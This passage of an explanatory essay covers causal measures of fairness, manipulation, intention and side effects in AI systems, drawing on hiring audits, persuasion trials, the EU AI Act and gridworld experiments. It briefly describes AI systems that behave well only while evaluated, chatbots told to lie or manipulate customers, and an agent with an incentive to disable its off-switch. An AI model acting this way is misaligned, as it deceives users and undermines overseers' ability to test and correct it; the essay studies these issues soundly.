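The natural direct effect is −10 points, the effect along the two unfair routes is −18 points, and the total effect is −14 points. An employer that looked only at the total effect would underestimate the unfairness, because women's additional degrees offset part of it.

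The natural indirect effect keeps the direct route as it would be for a man and changes the other two. This gives a rate of 20 + 4 + 24 = 48%, so the effect is −4 points. Makhlouf and colleagues criticise this measure for mixing fair and unfair effects. Here it combines a loss of 8 points through the hobby with a gain of 4 through the degree.

Chiappa and Gillam apply the same idea to individuals. A decision about a woman is fair if it would have been the same were her sex different only along the unfair causal paths. In this hypothetical case, she keeps her actual degree, but she has the hobby she would have had as a man, and the employer treats her as a man. Richens and colleagues also measure harm along chosen causal paths in the stolen golf clubs case.

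### When two routes share a variable

The second row of the table describes people who are women when the employer decides but have the hobbies and degrees they would have had as men. No experiment on sex could produce such people. Correa, Lee and Bareinboim (2021), in *Nested Counterfactual Identification from Arbitrary Surrogate Experiments*, prove that the probability can be rewritten as a sum over the possible values z of hobby and degree:

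P(D(1, Z(0)) = 1) = Σ P(D(1, z) = 1 and Z(0) = z).

Each term concerns two potential outcomes of the same person, so the sum generally depends on their joint distribution. But if whatever else influences the decision is unrelated to whatever else influences hobby and degree, each term is a product,

P(D(1, z) = 1) × P(Z(0) = z),

and both factors are interventional. To separate the hobby route from the degree route, we also need to assume that nothing unrecorded affects both.

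The first assumption is doubtful when a human recruiter makes the decision, because the recruiter may respond to confidence that also helped the applicant finish her degree. It is much safer when software calculates the chance of an offer from three recorded fields, since nothing else about the applicant can influence the result. Makhlouf and colleagues warn that without some assumption of this kind, direct and indirect effects may not be identifiable even if researchers can run any experiment they like.

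A different problem arises when a fair route and an unfair route pass through the same variable. Suppose a system rejects applicants whose CV and reference letter disagree about whether they took a career break. Sex may affect whether someone takes a break, and the break affects the decision both through the CV and through the letter:

Sex → Break → Decision

Sex → Break → Letter → Decision

CVs and letters are always accurate, so they never disagree and the system rejects nobody. Half of men and half of women take a break. To find the effect of sex through the letter alone, we have to combine the letter a person would have as a woman with the CV the same person would have as a man. The two disagree exactly when the person's sex changes whether they take a break. That never happens under the coin model, so the effect is zero, but it always happens under the flip model, so the system would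 reject everyone.

Researchers call this pattern a kite because of its shape. Makhlouf and colleagues report a theorem by Avin, Shpitser and Pearl that if there are no hidden common causes, a path-specific effect is identifiable unless the graph contains a kite. The hiring graph doesn't contain one, because the routes through hobby and degree separate as soon as they leave sex. In the career-break example, the employer could avoid the problem by classifying both routes as fair or both as unfair. It would then need to know how often men and women take breaks, but not whether the same person would take one both as a man and as a woman.

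### Bounds on unfairness

When data and assumptions do not identify an effect, evaluators can calculate the range of values consistent with both. *PC-Fairness* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) presented an early general method. It lists every way each variable could respond to its causes, like the four kinds of applicant in the test example. A computer then searches for the mix of responses that makes the effect as small or as large as possible while reproducing the data. The paper calls a decision fair if the whole range lies between −0.1 and 0.1, and discriminatory if the whole range lies outside those limits.

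On synthetic data with a hidden common cause, the method gave ranges for four groups of people that were each exactly 1.0 wide, too wide to show whether there was discrimination. On synthetic data without hidden common causes, the range for one path-specific effect was only 0.006 wide and showed discrimination. An earlier method had given a range of −0.26 to 0.27 for the same effect.

Wu and colleagues also used Adult, a dataset of 65,123 records with attributes such as sex, education and income. For eight groups defined by age, education and marital status, the ranges were between 0.04 and 0.27 wide. By their threshold, four groups faced discrimination, one did not, and the other three were undecided. An earlier method designed for counterfactual fairness had left four undecided.

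Rho and colleagues applied a newer method to COMPAS, with a risk score above 5 on a scale from 1 to 10 as the outcome. They sampled many models that fit the data and a causal graph, and reported the range that contained 95% of the results.

| Study and data | Effect | Range | Width | Settled? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues, synthetic, hidden common cause | Path-specific, first group | −0.455 to 0.545 | 1.00 | No |
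| Wu and colleagues, synthetic, no hidden common cause | Path-specific | 0.177 to 0.184 | 0.006 | Yes, unfair |
| Rho and colleagues, COMPAS, race | Spurious | 0.235 to 0.277 | 0.04 | Yes, above zero |
| Rho and colleagues, COMPAS, age | Direct | −0.235 to 0.001 | 0.24 | Barely not |
| Rho and colleagues, COMPAS, sex | Indirect | −0.058 to 0.174 | 0.23 | No |

The spurious effect is the part of the gap between groups that comes from common causes instead of the attribute itself. The narrow range for race follows almost entirely from the graph, although it looks like the study's clearest result. The graph has no path from race to the score, so changing a defendant's race would not change the score, and COMPAS is counterfactually fair with respect to race by assumption. The spurious effect must therefore equal the whole 25-percentage-point gap in the records.

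If we instead accept Kusner and colleagues' expectation that race shares no common causes with the outcome, the same 25 points are entirely an effect of race. Kusner and colleagues also give a reason to think that the graph may be missing a route from race to the score through prior offences. Segregation influences where people live, and police make more arrests in the neighbourhoods they patrol most, so race could affect a defendant's number of prior offences, which the graph treats as a cause of the score.

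Analysts who are unsure about hidden common causes can also assume a limit on how strong those causes are and calculate how wide the range becomes, as Schröder, Frauen and Feuerriegel (2023) propose in *Causal Fairness Under Unobserved Confounding*.

### What a name swap changes

Auditors of language models often write a prompt about a person, change the name or pronouns, and compare the model's answers, without using a causal graph.

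Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, tested fourteen models released between May 2023 and April 2026. They wrote pairs of fictitious applications for real job postings. The two applications in a pair were identical except that one had a distinctively Black name and the other a distinctively White name. Each model judged 24,024 pairs, answering yes or no on whether to give each applicant a phone interview.

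The oldest model, GPT-3.5-turbo, accepted only the White-named applicant in 953 pairs and only the Black-named applicant in 443, a difference of 510 pairs, or 2.12% of the total. None of the thirteen later models significantly favoured White names, and nine favoured Black names, by up to 3.01 percentage points. GPT-5.4-mini, from March 2026, showed no significant gap by race or sex.

Such audits can show how many individual decisions change with the applicant's name, which a trial on people cannot. Gao and colleagues submitted both versions of every application, using settings that make a model's answers deterministic, so they observed both potential outcomes. Llama-3.1-8B, the model with the largest average gap in favour of Black names, gave different answers in 3,643 pairs. From the size of the gap, we can calculate that it accepted only the White-named applicant in about 1,460 of them.

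Many reversals may have little to do with race, however. In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) changed the patient's gender in 919 medical questions, and the model DeepSeek-R1 changed its answer 14.9% of the time. It did so almost as often, 14.1% of the time, when they only paraphrased a sentence. They also reanalysed an earlier study that had reported sensitivity to patients' gender and to writing style. With paraphrases as the baseline, only 5 of 120 tests were significant. Using the same method, they did find clear gender bias when models guessed people's occupations from their biographies.

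Sensitivity to wording should produce reversals in both directions about equally often, so it poorly explains a split of 953 to 443. It could still account for many of the 1,396 reversals. The average gap is therefore better evidence of racial bias than the number of reversals is.

But an average can also miss unfairness, as it does in the flip model. In *Bias in the Tails*, Nghiem, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2026) had four models write nearly a million summaries of résumés under different names. The facts in the summaries stayed largely the same, but the evaluative language varied with the name, mostly in extreme cases. When another model made simulated hiring decisions from the summaries, its decisions were unstable in both directions, which an audit of average gaps could overlook.

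An audit's results also depend on its format. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) describes a preregistered study by Vohra and Ravikiran of name swaps in hiring, lending and medical triage. None of the study's 36 planned comparisons was significant after correction for multiple testing. Asking for rankings instead of ratings made about as much difference as changing the demographics did.

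Even a flawless name swap measures only how the model responds to an edited text. It does not show what would have happened to the applicant if she had belonged to another group, because she might then have had a different education, career and résumé. *Achieving Counterfactual Fairness with Imperfect Structural Causal Model* (2023) points out that, in datasets generally, changing only the sensitive attribute ignores its effects on a person's other features.

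In the hiring example, swapping the applicant's sex on the form would reveal the 10-point penalty on the direct route. It would miss the 8 points lost through the hobby, because the edited application would still list that hobby. In the test example, an auditor who changed the group and left the score alone would find no difference in either model, even though in one of them the offers are unfair to everyone.

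Some edits don't describe a possible person. *EQUITRIAGE* (2026), an audit of emergency triage, leaves out cases such as pregnancy and prostate complaints because a patient of the other sex could not plausibly have them. It also runs separate tests that change only the stated gender or only the name, including swaps between two Black women's names. Those swaps are a baseline for how much the model responds to a new name when race and gender stay the same.

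### Can anyone intervene on race or sex?

Every definition in the first table except equalised odds and demographic parity involves setting the protected attribute to a value. Some critics think this makes no sense for race or sex. The statistician Paul Holland held that something can be a cause only if it could in principle be a treatment in an experiment, and no experimenter could change the sex an adult applicant has had since birth.

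The imagined change of race is also hard to specify. Kusner and colleagues note that if a person's race is a protected attribute, her mother's race should be one too, since it helps determine the person's race. It is unclear whether the imagined applicant then has different parents and, if she does, in what sense she is the same applicant. And if belonging to a racial group partly consists of being treated in certain ways, we cannot imagine changing someone's race and then ask how her treatment would change as a result.

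One reply is that a structural causal model doesn't require a feasible experiment. An analyst can replace the equation for A with A ← 1 and solve the rest, just as physicists can calculate what would happen if the moon were heavier. This makes the definitions mathematically meaningful, but the analyst still has to decide how the equations should describe a person whose race is different, and no trial could check that decision.

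Another reply is to change what the decision-maker perceives. Loftus and colleagues write of a person's "perceived race", and an auditor can change the name on an application. This is a real intervention and fits the ordinary idea of discrimination by an employer, but it leaves out any disadvantage that had already shaped the application. Some ambiguity also remains, because changing a name, a pronoun or an explicit statement of gender may have different effects. Yang and colleagues suggest specifying the edit more precisely, showing that the result is stable across several versions, or estimating an average over versions.

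Researchers can also intervene on a proxy instead of the attribute. Makhlouf and colleagues describe a definition, "no proxy discrimination", under which the distribution of decisions must be the same whichever value someone sets the proxy to:

P(D = 1 given do(R = r)) = P(D = 1 given do(R = r′)).

An auditor could test hiring software against this definition by editing the hobby field, without imagining anyone as a member of another group. This test would detect the 20 points for a mechanical hobby but not the 10-point penalty for being a woman, so the auditor would need a separate test for the direct effect of gender.

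## Manipulation and the intention behind it

Manipulation, like discrimination, depends on how an effect comes about. A salesman who changes our mind with a good argument hasn't manipulated us, but one who changes it with a lie probably has, even if we buy the same thing at the same price.

Manipulation has no agreed definition. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) identifies four components that definitions draw on, though few definitions include all of them. Each component requires different knowledge.

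| Component | Meaning for an AI system | What an evaluator needs to know |
|---|---|---|
| Incentive | Influencing people raises the system's reward in training | Which variables affect which in the training set-up |
| Intent | The system influences people as part of a plan or reasoning process that serves some objective | The system's model of the world, or how it would act if the influence no longer served the objective |
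| Covertness | The person is unaware of how the system is trying to change her | What the person understood at the time |
| Harm | The influence leaves her worse off | How she would have fared without it |

Covertness mostly concerns what actually happened, but it is hard to measure. People may misunderstand how a system works, and asking them whether it influenced them can lead them to say yes.

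Harm again requires a default to compare against. Carroll and colleagues see serious problems with comparing a person's beliefs and preferences with those she had before using the system. People change anyway, and many changes are good. A news recommender, for example, ought to update its readers' beliefs. The alternative default is an estimate of how she would have changed without the system.

### Three claims about a sales chatbot

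Suppose a shop runs a very large randomised trial of a sales chatbot. Of the customers who talk to the chatbot, 50% buy the product, compared with 40% of those who shop without it. Leila talked to the chatbot and bought the product. A critic might make three different claims:

1. The chatbot makes people more likely to buy. This is an interventional claim, and the trial confirms it, with an average effect of ten percentage points.
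2. The chatbot changed Leila's decision. This is a counterfactual claim, because it depends on what she would have done without the chatbot.
3. The chatbot changed her decision by an illegitimate route, such as a false warning that only two items were left. This claim concerns a path-specific effect.

The second claim depends on the joint distribution, and these are the two most extreme populations that fit the trial.

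| Kind of customer | Without the chatbot | With the chatbot | Fewest decisions changed | Most decisions changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buys either way | buys | buys | 40% | 0% |
| Won over | doesn't buy | buys | 10% | 50% |
| Put off | buys | doesn't buy | 0% | 40% |
| Never buys | doesn't buy | doesn't buy | 50% | 10% |

The same calculation as for Ruth's default puts the probability that the chatbot changed Leila's decision between 20% (10/50) and 100% (50/50). It is exactly 20% if the chatbot never puts anyone off, but it may put some people off, as pushy salesmen do.

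To investigate the third claim, the shop could add a group of customers and instruct the same chatbot never to lie to them about stock. If 48% of them buy, permission to lie adds two percentage points to sales. But among customers who bought from the lying chatbot, the share who would not have bought from the honest one could be anywhere from 4% (2/50) to 100%.

Even the two points are not exactly the effect of the lie, because a chatbot that can't lie about stock will say something else and the customer will reply differently. To isolate its effect, we would have to remove the lie and keep the rest of the conversation as it would have been with the lie. The result is a nested quantity, like the decision a female applicant would get if she had the hobby she would have had as a man.

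### What the AI Act requires regulators to prove

Article 5(1)(a) of the EU's AI Act, quoted earlier, contains elements of all three claims. It prohibits subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques that have "the objective, or the effect" of materially distorting people's behaviour by impairing their ability to make an informed decision. The techniques must also lead people to take harmful decisions they would not otherwise have taken.

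Read literally, this requires counterfactual knowledge, but much weaker evidence is enough under the European Commission's *EU Commission guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act*, which date from February 2025. (They are non-binding, according to the German regulator's page, the Bundesnetzagentur's *Prohibited practices*.)

The guidelines require a plausible causal link between the technique, the distorted behaviour and the harm. The distortion need not have happened yet, as long as the system is likely or able to cause it. This standard comes from consumer law, under which authorities have to prove only that a practice is likely to affect an average consumer's decision, not that it changed anyone's decision. According to a footnote, the average-consumer test "is not a statistical test", so authorities need not prove that the practice affected a certain percentage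 of consumers.

If the shop's trial shows that the chatbot raises the purchase rate by ten percentage points, a regulator can still conclude that at least 10% of customers bought something they would not otherwise have bought, although nobody can say which ones. The Act also covers distortion of the behaviour of "a group of persons", so their identities may not matter.

However, the trial compares the chatbot with no chatbot, and the Act is about the technique. The comparison between the lying and honest chatbots is more relevant, and it shows a difference of only two points. It is also unclear what either figure implies about an average consumer, whose decision could stay the same even if a tenth of customers change theirs. A trial with no average effect would not clear the shop either, because the customers the chatbot put off could offset those it won over.

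The guidelines let authorities consider specific individuals when the average is a poor guide, for example because the manipulation is highly personalised. The evidence must then concern people like Leila, but the standard is still whether the system can undermine their autonomy.

The ban does not strictly require manipulation to be covert or intended by a human. The European Commission's *Recital 29* also covers techniques that people notice but can't resist. The guidelines apply the ban to systems that learned to manipulate from their training data or from human feedback, even if nobody wanted them to. They make an exception for manipulative behaviour that is "merely incidental", provided the company took suitable precautions. Regulators may therefore have to distinguish incidental from systematic influence, which formal definitions of an AI system's intention are also meant to do.

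### What the persuasion experiments measured

Large randomised experiments have shown that language models can change people's opinions on average. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) ran three experiments with 76,977 UK adults, 19 language models and 707 political issues. They compared people a model had tried to persuade with a control group that had no persuasive conversation. The most persuasive unmodified model they report, a March 2025 version of GPT-4o that newer models have since replaced, moved average opinion by 11.76 points on a 100-point scale. A month after one of the experiments, 36% to 42% of the original effect remained.

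They also assigned persuasion strategies at random. Models told to use facts and evidence moved opinion by 10.60 points, compared with 8.34 points for models told only to be as persuasive as possible. The methods that made models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate.

The experiments do not establish that people were persuaded by the false claims, because the instruction to use facts also changed how many claims the models made. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation with this instruction, and fewer than 10 with the other instructions. The 2.26-point difference is the total effect of the instruction. To find the effect of the falsehoods, researchers would have to vary accuracy while keeping the number of claims the same.

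*Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) reports a trial of 12,988 people with two defaults for comparison. Some participants discussed immigration with one of four chatbots, some watched a short video of a human advocate making the case, and some watched an unrelated video. Comparing the group averages for the chatbots and the unrelated video shows whether the chatbots persuade people at all. Comparing the averages for the chatbots and the advocate shows whether the chatbots differ from a method campaigns already have, and this difference was statistically significant.

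Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, came closer to testing the third claim. In nine studies with 10,101 people in the US, the UK and India, they gave Gemini 3 Pro a hidden goal, such as promoting a policy, an investment fund or a food supplement. They told one version to use manipulative techniques, including appeals to fear and false urgency, and told another version with the same kind of goal not to deceive. A third group of participants read one-sided flip cards instead.

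| Topic | Chatbots compared with flip cards | Manipulative version compared with the other |
|---|---|---|
| Public policy | Both versions changed or strengthened more beliefs and won more support for petitions | No significant difference |
| Finance | Both versions changed or strengthened more beliefs and led more people to invest a bonus | Strengthened more beliefs |
| Health | The manipulative version changed more beliefs; the other strengthened fewer | Changed more beliefs |

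In the policy conversations, 30.3% of the manipulative version's responses contained a manipulative technique, compared with 8.8% of the other version's, but the two versions' effects on people did not differ significantly. The finance and health results are some evidence that manipulative instructions can make a chatbot more effective. But those instructions may also have changed the rest of the conversation, as in the shop's trial. Akbulut and colleagues call their measure "persuasive efficacy" because it does not separate the effect of manipulation from that of ordinary persuasion.

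They recorded each participant's beliefs before and after the conversation, but this does not establish the second claim either, because someone who changed her mind after talking to the chatbot might also have changed it after reading the flip cards. The stakes were also small for ethical reasons (a bonus of about a dollar in the finance study, for example), while the AI Act concerns significant harm.

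### Incentives to change what people want

Evaluators can look for an incentive to manipulate people before anyone uses the system. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, use a definition that Everitt and others had proposed in 2021, called an instrumental control incentive. Consider a system that recommends articles and receives a reward for each click. The recommendation affects clicks by two routes:

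Recommendation → Clicks

Recommendation → Preferences → Clicks

Let a* be the best recommendation for the system, a another one it could have made, Z the user's preferences and U the reward. The system has an instrumental control incentive over the user's preferences if, for some a,

expected U(a*, Z(a)) ≠ expected U(a*).

The left-hand side combines the best recommendation with the preferences the user would have had after a different recommendation. If this substitution changes the expected reward, the system could gain or lose from controlling her preferences separately from everything else it affects.

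The nested formula could be hard to calculate, but there is a simple graph test. A causal graph permits the incentive if and only if it contains a directed path from the system's action, through the variable in question, to the reward. Evaluators who know which variables affect which can therefore rule out an incentive without running a trial or knowing the equations. Finding a path shows only that some equations that fit the graph would create the incentive, and the true equations may not be among them.

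Carroll and colleagues warn that drawing the graph can be difficult, partly because the boundary between a person's preferences and her beliefs is unclear. An incentive is also neither sufficient nor necessary for manipulation. A system with the incentive may never learn to exploit it, and a system that acts at random could manipulate someone by chance.

### Rewards that ignore the user's preferences

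Farquhar and colleagues propose removing the incentive by changing what the system maximises. They call part of the world "delicate" if it is hard to write a good reward for it and deliberate influence could easily damage it. A user's preferences are an example. An ordinary system maximises the expected value of U(a), which is the same as U(a, Z(a)). Under a path-specific objective, it instead maximises the expected value of

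U(a, Z(a₀)),

where a₀ is a default action. The system gets credit for what its action does by other routes, but the calculation sets the user's preferences to what they would have been under the default. Changing them therefore earns the system nothing.

In the paper's example, a robot has to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long path gives a reward of 1. The short path would give a reward of 10, but someone is standing in the way. An ordinary robot pushes the person into a river and takes the short path. Under the path-specific objective, the value of the short path is calculated as if the person stayed there whatever the robot did, so it is worth nothing and the robot takes the long path. But if the person falls into the river by accident, the robot takes the short path.

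When there is only one time step, experiments can identify the path-specific effect in their model, which assumes that the noise terms are independent. When there are several, they generally can't, even under that assumption. Suppose a recommendation affects whether a user returns the next day, and returning affects both her clicks and her preferences:

Recommendation → Return → Clicks

Recommendation → Return → Preferences → Clicks

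The objective should include the first route and exclude the second. It therefore has to use the clicks of a user who returned because of the actual recommendation but has the preferences she would have had under the default. Under the default, she might not have returned. The result depends on whether the same people would return after each recommendation, which experiments can't show, as in the career-break example.

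Designers can still calculate the effect in a simulation whose equations they know, or they can make extra assumptions. Farquhar and colleagues suggest estimating the default preferences by simulating a trusted policy, using a rule for how preferences usually develop, or holding the preferences at their starting values.

They tested all three methods on a simulated recommender with ten types of user and ten types of article. Users became more interested in whatever they saw, and users who clicked became more likely to return. An ordinary system gradually favoured predictable users and made their tastes more predictable. All three reduced the change in preferences without meaningfully reducing accuracy, and simulating a trusted policy worked slightly better than the other two.

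However, none of them stopped preferences from changing. Even random recommendations caused some change, and accurate ones caused more because they showed people the same topics repeatedly. Removing the incentive is enough only if unintended influence is harmless, which Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge is hard to prove.

In a post on the Alignment Forum, Ward, Everitt and colleagues describe this as the difference between trying not to influence someone and not trying to influence them. They note that one definition of manipulation requires influence to be both intentional and covert, so a recommender that isn't trying to change people's preferences doesn't manipulate them, however much their preferences change. Under the AI Act, an effect can be enough even without intent.

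### When is an outcome intended?

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, who also proposed the definition of blameworthiness, define intention using an agent's own beliefs and utility. In Carroll and colleagues' paraphrase, an agent intends an action if it performs the action, could have done something else, and expects no alternative to be better.

To intend an outcome, an agent must have acted partly to influence the relevant variable, and the outcome must be both possible and the best available value of that variable for the agent. For example, a robotic surgeon that operates on a patient who will certainly die without surgery, and will probably die with it, still intends the patient to survive.

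In *The Reasons that Agents Act*, Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024) propose a different test. An agent intended to cause an outcome if another action would have been just as good for the agent, had that action been guaranteed to cause the same outcome. For example, Bob burns down his garage to collect the insurance money, and the fire also destroys Alice's car. If Bob were going to get the money anyway, he would have no reason to start the fire, so he intended to get the money. If Alice's car were going to be destroyed anyway, he would still start the fire, so he did not intend to destroy it.

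For a single outcome O, the main condition is

expected U(π) ≤ expected U(π′, O(π)),

where π is the agent's policy and π′ is an alternative. On the right, the agent follows the alternative but gets the outcome that its actual policy would have produced. The full definition also handles agents with several reasons and requires that the list of intended outcomes contain nothing superfluous.

Suppose a recommender can show comedy, drama or addictive content, and its utility is 1 if the user watches and 0 otherwise. The user wants comedy half the time and drama the other half. She always watches addictive content, but watches comedy or drama only when she wants it. Always showing addictive content therefore has an expected utility of 1, while always showing comedy has 0.5. If she were guaranteed to watch, showing comedy would also be worth 1, so the recommender showed addictive content in order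 to make her watch.

The two definitions disagree if the user sometimes falls asleep with the app running, which gives the recommender an especially high reward. Although the recommender can't make her fall asleep, Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition implies that it intends her to watch only when she falls asleep, because that is its best outcome. Ward and colleagues' definition gives the more natural answer that the recommender intends her to watch only when its choice makes a difference.

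However, intention is not enough to show manipulation. A recommender that always shows the user what she wants also intends her to watch. The addictive policy differs in how it keeps her watching, and perhaps in the harm it does.

### Testing an AI system's intentions

The formula for intention is counterfactual because it combines the results of two policies in the same situation. It also uses the agent's beliefs, which may be wrong. Ward and colleagues therefore give a second, behavioural definition that evaluators can test directly by guaranteeing the outcome and seeing whether the agent changes what it does. The two definitions agree if the agent always adapts optimally to changes in its environment and departs from a policy only when it expects to gain.

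Ordinary trials of an action's effects can't replace this test. Compagno (2024), in *Identifying Intended Effects with Causal Models*, points out that we could know every effect of an action and still not know which one the agent wanted. Sport makes people fitter and wins some of them medals. To find out whether athletes train for the medals, we could change the consequences of training by barring a random half of them from competitions, and then measure whether they train less.

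Such experiments are easier to run on AI systems than on people, because evaluators can test the same model on many versions of a situation. For example, the shop could tell its chatbot that the customer has already paid. If the chatbot then stops warning about low stock, this suggests it gave the warnings to secure the sale.

Ward and colleagues ran demonstrations of this kind on GPT-4, a model from 2023. When a user described a possible heart attack and asked about taking aspirin, the model told the user to call emergency services and not to self-treat. When the user added that an ambulance was already on the way, it recommended aspirin. This is evidence that the model intended its first answer to get the user to seek medical help.

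Another result was harder to interpret. GPT-4 translated French instructions for making an explosive, but refused when the user added that they already knew how to make it. Under the behavioural definition, the model intended to teach the user to make the explosive. However, the added sentence also named the explosive, which may have helped the model recognise what the text was about or made it give more weight to avoiding harm. As with name swaps in fairness audits, an edit can change more than the evaluator wants. Evaluators could compare the added sentence with paraphrases of it, and with sentences that name the explosive without saying that the user already knows how to make it.

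A system may also respond to the test itself. The European Commission's guidelines give the example of a system that detects that it is being evaluated and behaves well until the evaluation ends. A test of intention is informative only if the system treats the altered situation as real.

Testing an incentive takes more resources because incentives come from training. Evaluators could retrain the recommender with a reward that doesn't depend on the user's preferences and see whether it learns different behaviour. This would show how the training set-up affects behaviour, but not what the existing system intends.

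### What behaviour reveals about a model of the world

If evaluators could infer a system's model of the world from its past behaviour, they might be able to predict what it would do in situations they haven't tested. Bellot and colleagues prove that this approach has limits. As in their results on harm, the system acts on an internal model. They assume this model correctly predicts the effects of the system's decisions in the environment where evaluators observe it.

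In their main example, a medical AI chooses between two treatments, and blood pressure also affects the result. The hospital then considers using the AI for patients who take another drug that keeps their blood pressure in the higher of two categories. Two internal models make identical predictions for ordinary patients, but opposite ones for the new patients. These are the success rates they predict:

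| Patients | Internal model | Treatment 0 | Treatment 1 | AI's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Either | 40% | 60% | Treatment 1 |
| Taking the other drug | First | 20% | 80% | Treatment 1 |
| Taking the other drug | Second | 80% | 40% | Treatment 0 |

Evaluators can't tell which model the AI has, however long they watch it treat ordinary patients. This is a problem of interventional knowledge, because nobody has observed the effect of setting blood pressure.

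The data still narrow the possibilities. Among ordinary patients, 40% have the higher blood pressure. All of these patients do well with treatment 1, and half of them, or 20% of all patients, do well with treatment 0. The AI's model must predict the same results for these patients when the other drug sets their blood pressure to the level they already have, but it could predict anything for the remaining 60%. Its predicted success rate must therefore be between 40% and 100% for treatment 1 and between 20% and 80% for treatment 0. The predicted advantage of treatment 1 is between −40 and +80 percentage points, so evaluators can't rule out either choice.

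Bellot and colleagues prove that evaluators can use this kind of calculation to rule out a decision after a known intervention if and only if some alternative is better under every internal model that fits the data. Evaluators are more likely to succeed if the new situation was already common in the data, or if they have also observed the system in environments where someone had set some of the same variables. But if the system learns only that something has changed, and not how, evaluators can't use its past behaviour to rule out any decision.

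We can learn even less from behaviour about whether a system "intends" to be fair, which Bellot and colleagues define by applying counterfactual fairness to its internal model. Suppose utility runs from 0 to 1, and the system correctly predicts an average of 0.7 for people in one group. Its model could predict any average from 0 to 1 for the same people had they belonged to the other group, so the difference could be anywhere from −0.7 to 0.3. Whatever the system does in that environment, this range includes zero and is 1 wide, so its behaviour there can't show that it intends to be unfair or that it is close to being fair.

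## Side effects measured against a world without the action

A system can also cause damage that its goal doesn't require. A robot that carries a box across a room may break a vase on the way, and software that removes a virus may delete files it could have kept. Researchers call such unnecessary changes side effects. Designers can't list everything a system should leave alone, so some researchers have tried to penalise side effects in general.

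Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, break these penalties down into a baseline and a measure of deviation from it. At each step the agent receives

task reward − β × d(s; s′),

where s is the state of the world after the action, s′ is the baseline state, d measures how far s deviates from s′, and β is the weight of the penalty. A suitable β allows the changes that a task requires. Nobody can make an omelette without breaking eggs, and the reward for the omelette outweighs the penalty. Walking around a vase costs only a little time, so breaking it isn't worth the penalty.

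The baseline corresponds to the default action in definitions of harm, but d measures a change in the world instead of a loss to a particular person.

### Three baselines

The simplest baseline is the state in which the agent started. It works if only the agent changes the environment. Krakovna and colleagues tested it in a gridworld (a small simulated world of squares) representing a conveyor-belt sushi restaurant. The agent has to reach a certain square while a dish of sushi moves along the belt towards a customer, who will eat it. Eating the sushi counts as an irreversible change from the starting state, so the agent has an incentive to take the dish off the belt first. Krakovna and colleagues call this interference.

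The inaction baseline is the state the world would be in now if the agent had done nothing from the start. The customer would have eaten the sushi anyway, so the agent has no reason to interfere. But this baseline creates a bad incentive in a second gridworld, where the agent earns a reward for taking a vase off a belt before it falls and breaks. If the agent had done nothing, the vase would be broken, so the agent is penalized for as long as the vase is intact. It therefore takes the vase off the belt, collects the reward and puts it back. Krakovna and colleagues call this offsetting.

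*Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) introduced the stepwise inaction baseline to prevent offsetting. This baseline is the state the world would be in if the agent had acted as it did until the latest step and then done nothing. Rescuing the vase then incurs only one penalty, and putting it back incurs another.

A stepwise comparison can miss delayed effects. If the agent puts a vase on the conveyor belt, the vase is still intact a moment later, and by the time it falls, the fall is part of the baseline. Both methods therefore simulate what would happen over the following steps if the agent did nothing more.

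Doing nothing can also be a poor standard of comparison. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of an agent driving along a winding road. If the agent stopped acting at any point, the car would crash, so the agent incurs no penalty for spilling coffee in the car.

### Measuring the deviation

One way to measure the deviation is by how hard it would be to return to the baseline state. However, this "unreachability" measure is at its maximum after any irreversible change, so breaking a hundred vases gets the same score as breaking one.

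Krakovna and colleagues propose relative reachability instead:

d(s; s′) = average over all states x of max{0, R(s′; x) − R(s; x)}.

R(s; x) is a number from 0 to 1 for how easily the agent could reach state x from state s. The measure counts the options the agent has lost compared with the baseline. Suppose a room contains two vases, each either intact or broken, so there are four possible states. With both vases intact, the agent could reach all four. After breaking one vase, it can reach only two, so the penalty is 1/2. After breaking both, it can reach only one, and the penalty is 3/4.

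Attainable utility replaces the list of states with a set of reward functions, each of which stands for a goal the agent might have had. In Krakovna and colleagues' notation,

d(s; s′) = average over reward functions r of |V_r(s′) − V_r(s)|,

where V_r(s) is the most reward of type r that the agent could obtain from s. This measure penalises gains as well as losses. Turner and colleagues explain why with an agent that people are about to switch off. Disabling the off-switch would increase what the agent could achieve, so a penalty for losses alone would not discourage it.

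These are the 2018 results for relative reachability when R also depends on how long it takes to reach a state:

| Baseline | Sushi world | Vase world |
|---|---|---|
| Starting state | Takes the sushi off the belt | Rescues the vase |
| Inaction | Leaves the sushi alone | Rescues the vase, then puts it back |
| Stepwise inaction | Leaves the sushi alone | Rescues the vase |

In a third environment, the agent could take a shortcut by pushing a box into a corner, where it would be stuck for good. Agents with the unreachability penalty took the shortcut under every baseline, while agents with the other two measures avoided it. Turner and colleagues compared seven agents in five gridworlds. Only one behaved well in all five, and it combined the stepwise baseline, absolute differences and simulation of delayed effects. Its reward functions were random, so the designers had not specified what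 counted as a side effect.

Tong, Lu and colleagues (2025) built a gridworld of this kind in *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism*, where an agent can free a trapped person only by smashing a vat. With a task reward and a side-effect penalty, the agent rescued the person in 0.3% of episodes. Adding a reward for empathy raised this to 99.8%. A side-effect penalty discourages the agent from causing damage but gives it no reason to prevent harm that would happen anyway.

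### Does the baseline share the same luck?

Krakovna and colleagues' 2018 implementation assumes a deterministic world, which has only one possible baseline state. In a random world, several things might have happened without the action, so the baseline can depend on whether the imagined run has the same chance events as the actual one.

Suppose a vase stands on one of two shelves, and a tremor tips over one of the shelves with equal probability. A robot in the room does nothing, both in the actual run and in the baseline run used for comparison. It gets a penalty if the vase breaks in the actual run but not in the baseline run. This never happens if the same tremor strikes in both runs, but if a simulator draws a new tremor for the baseline, the robot is penalized in 0.5 × 0.5 = 25% of runs, even though it did nothing.

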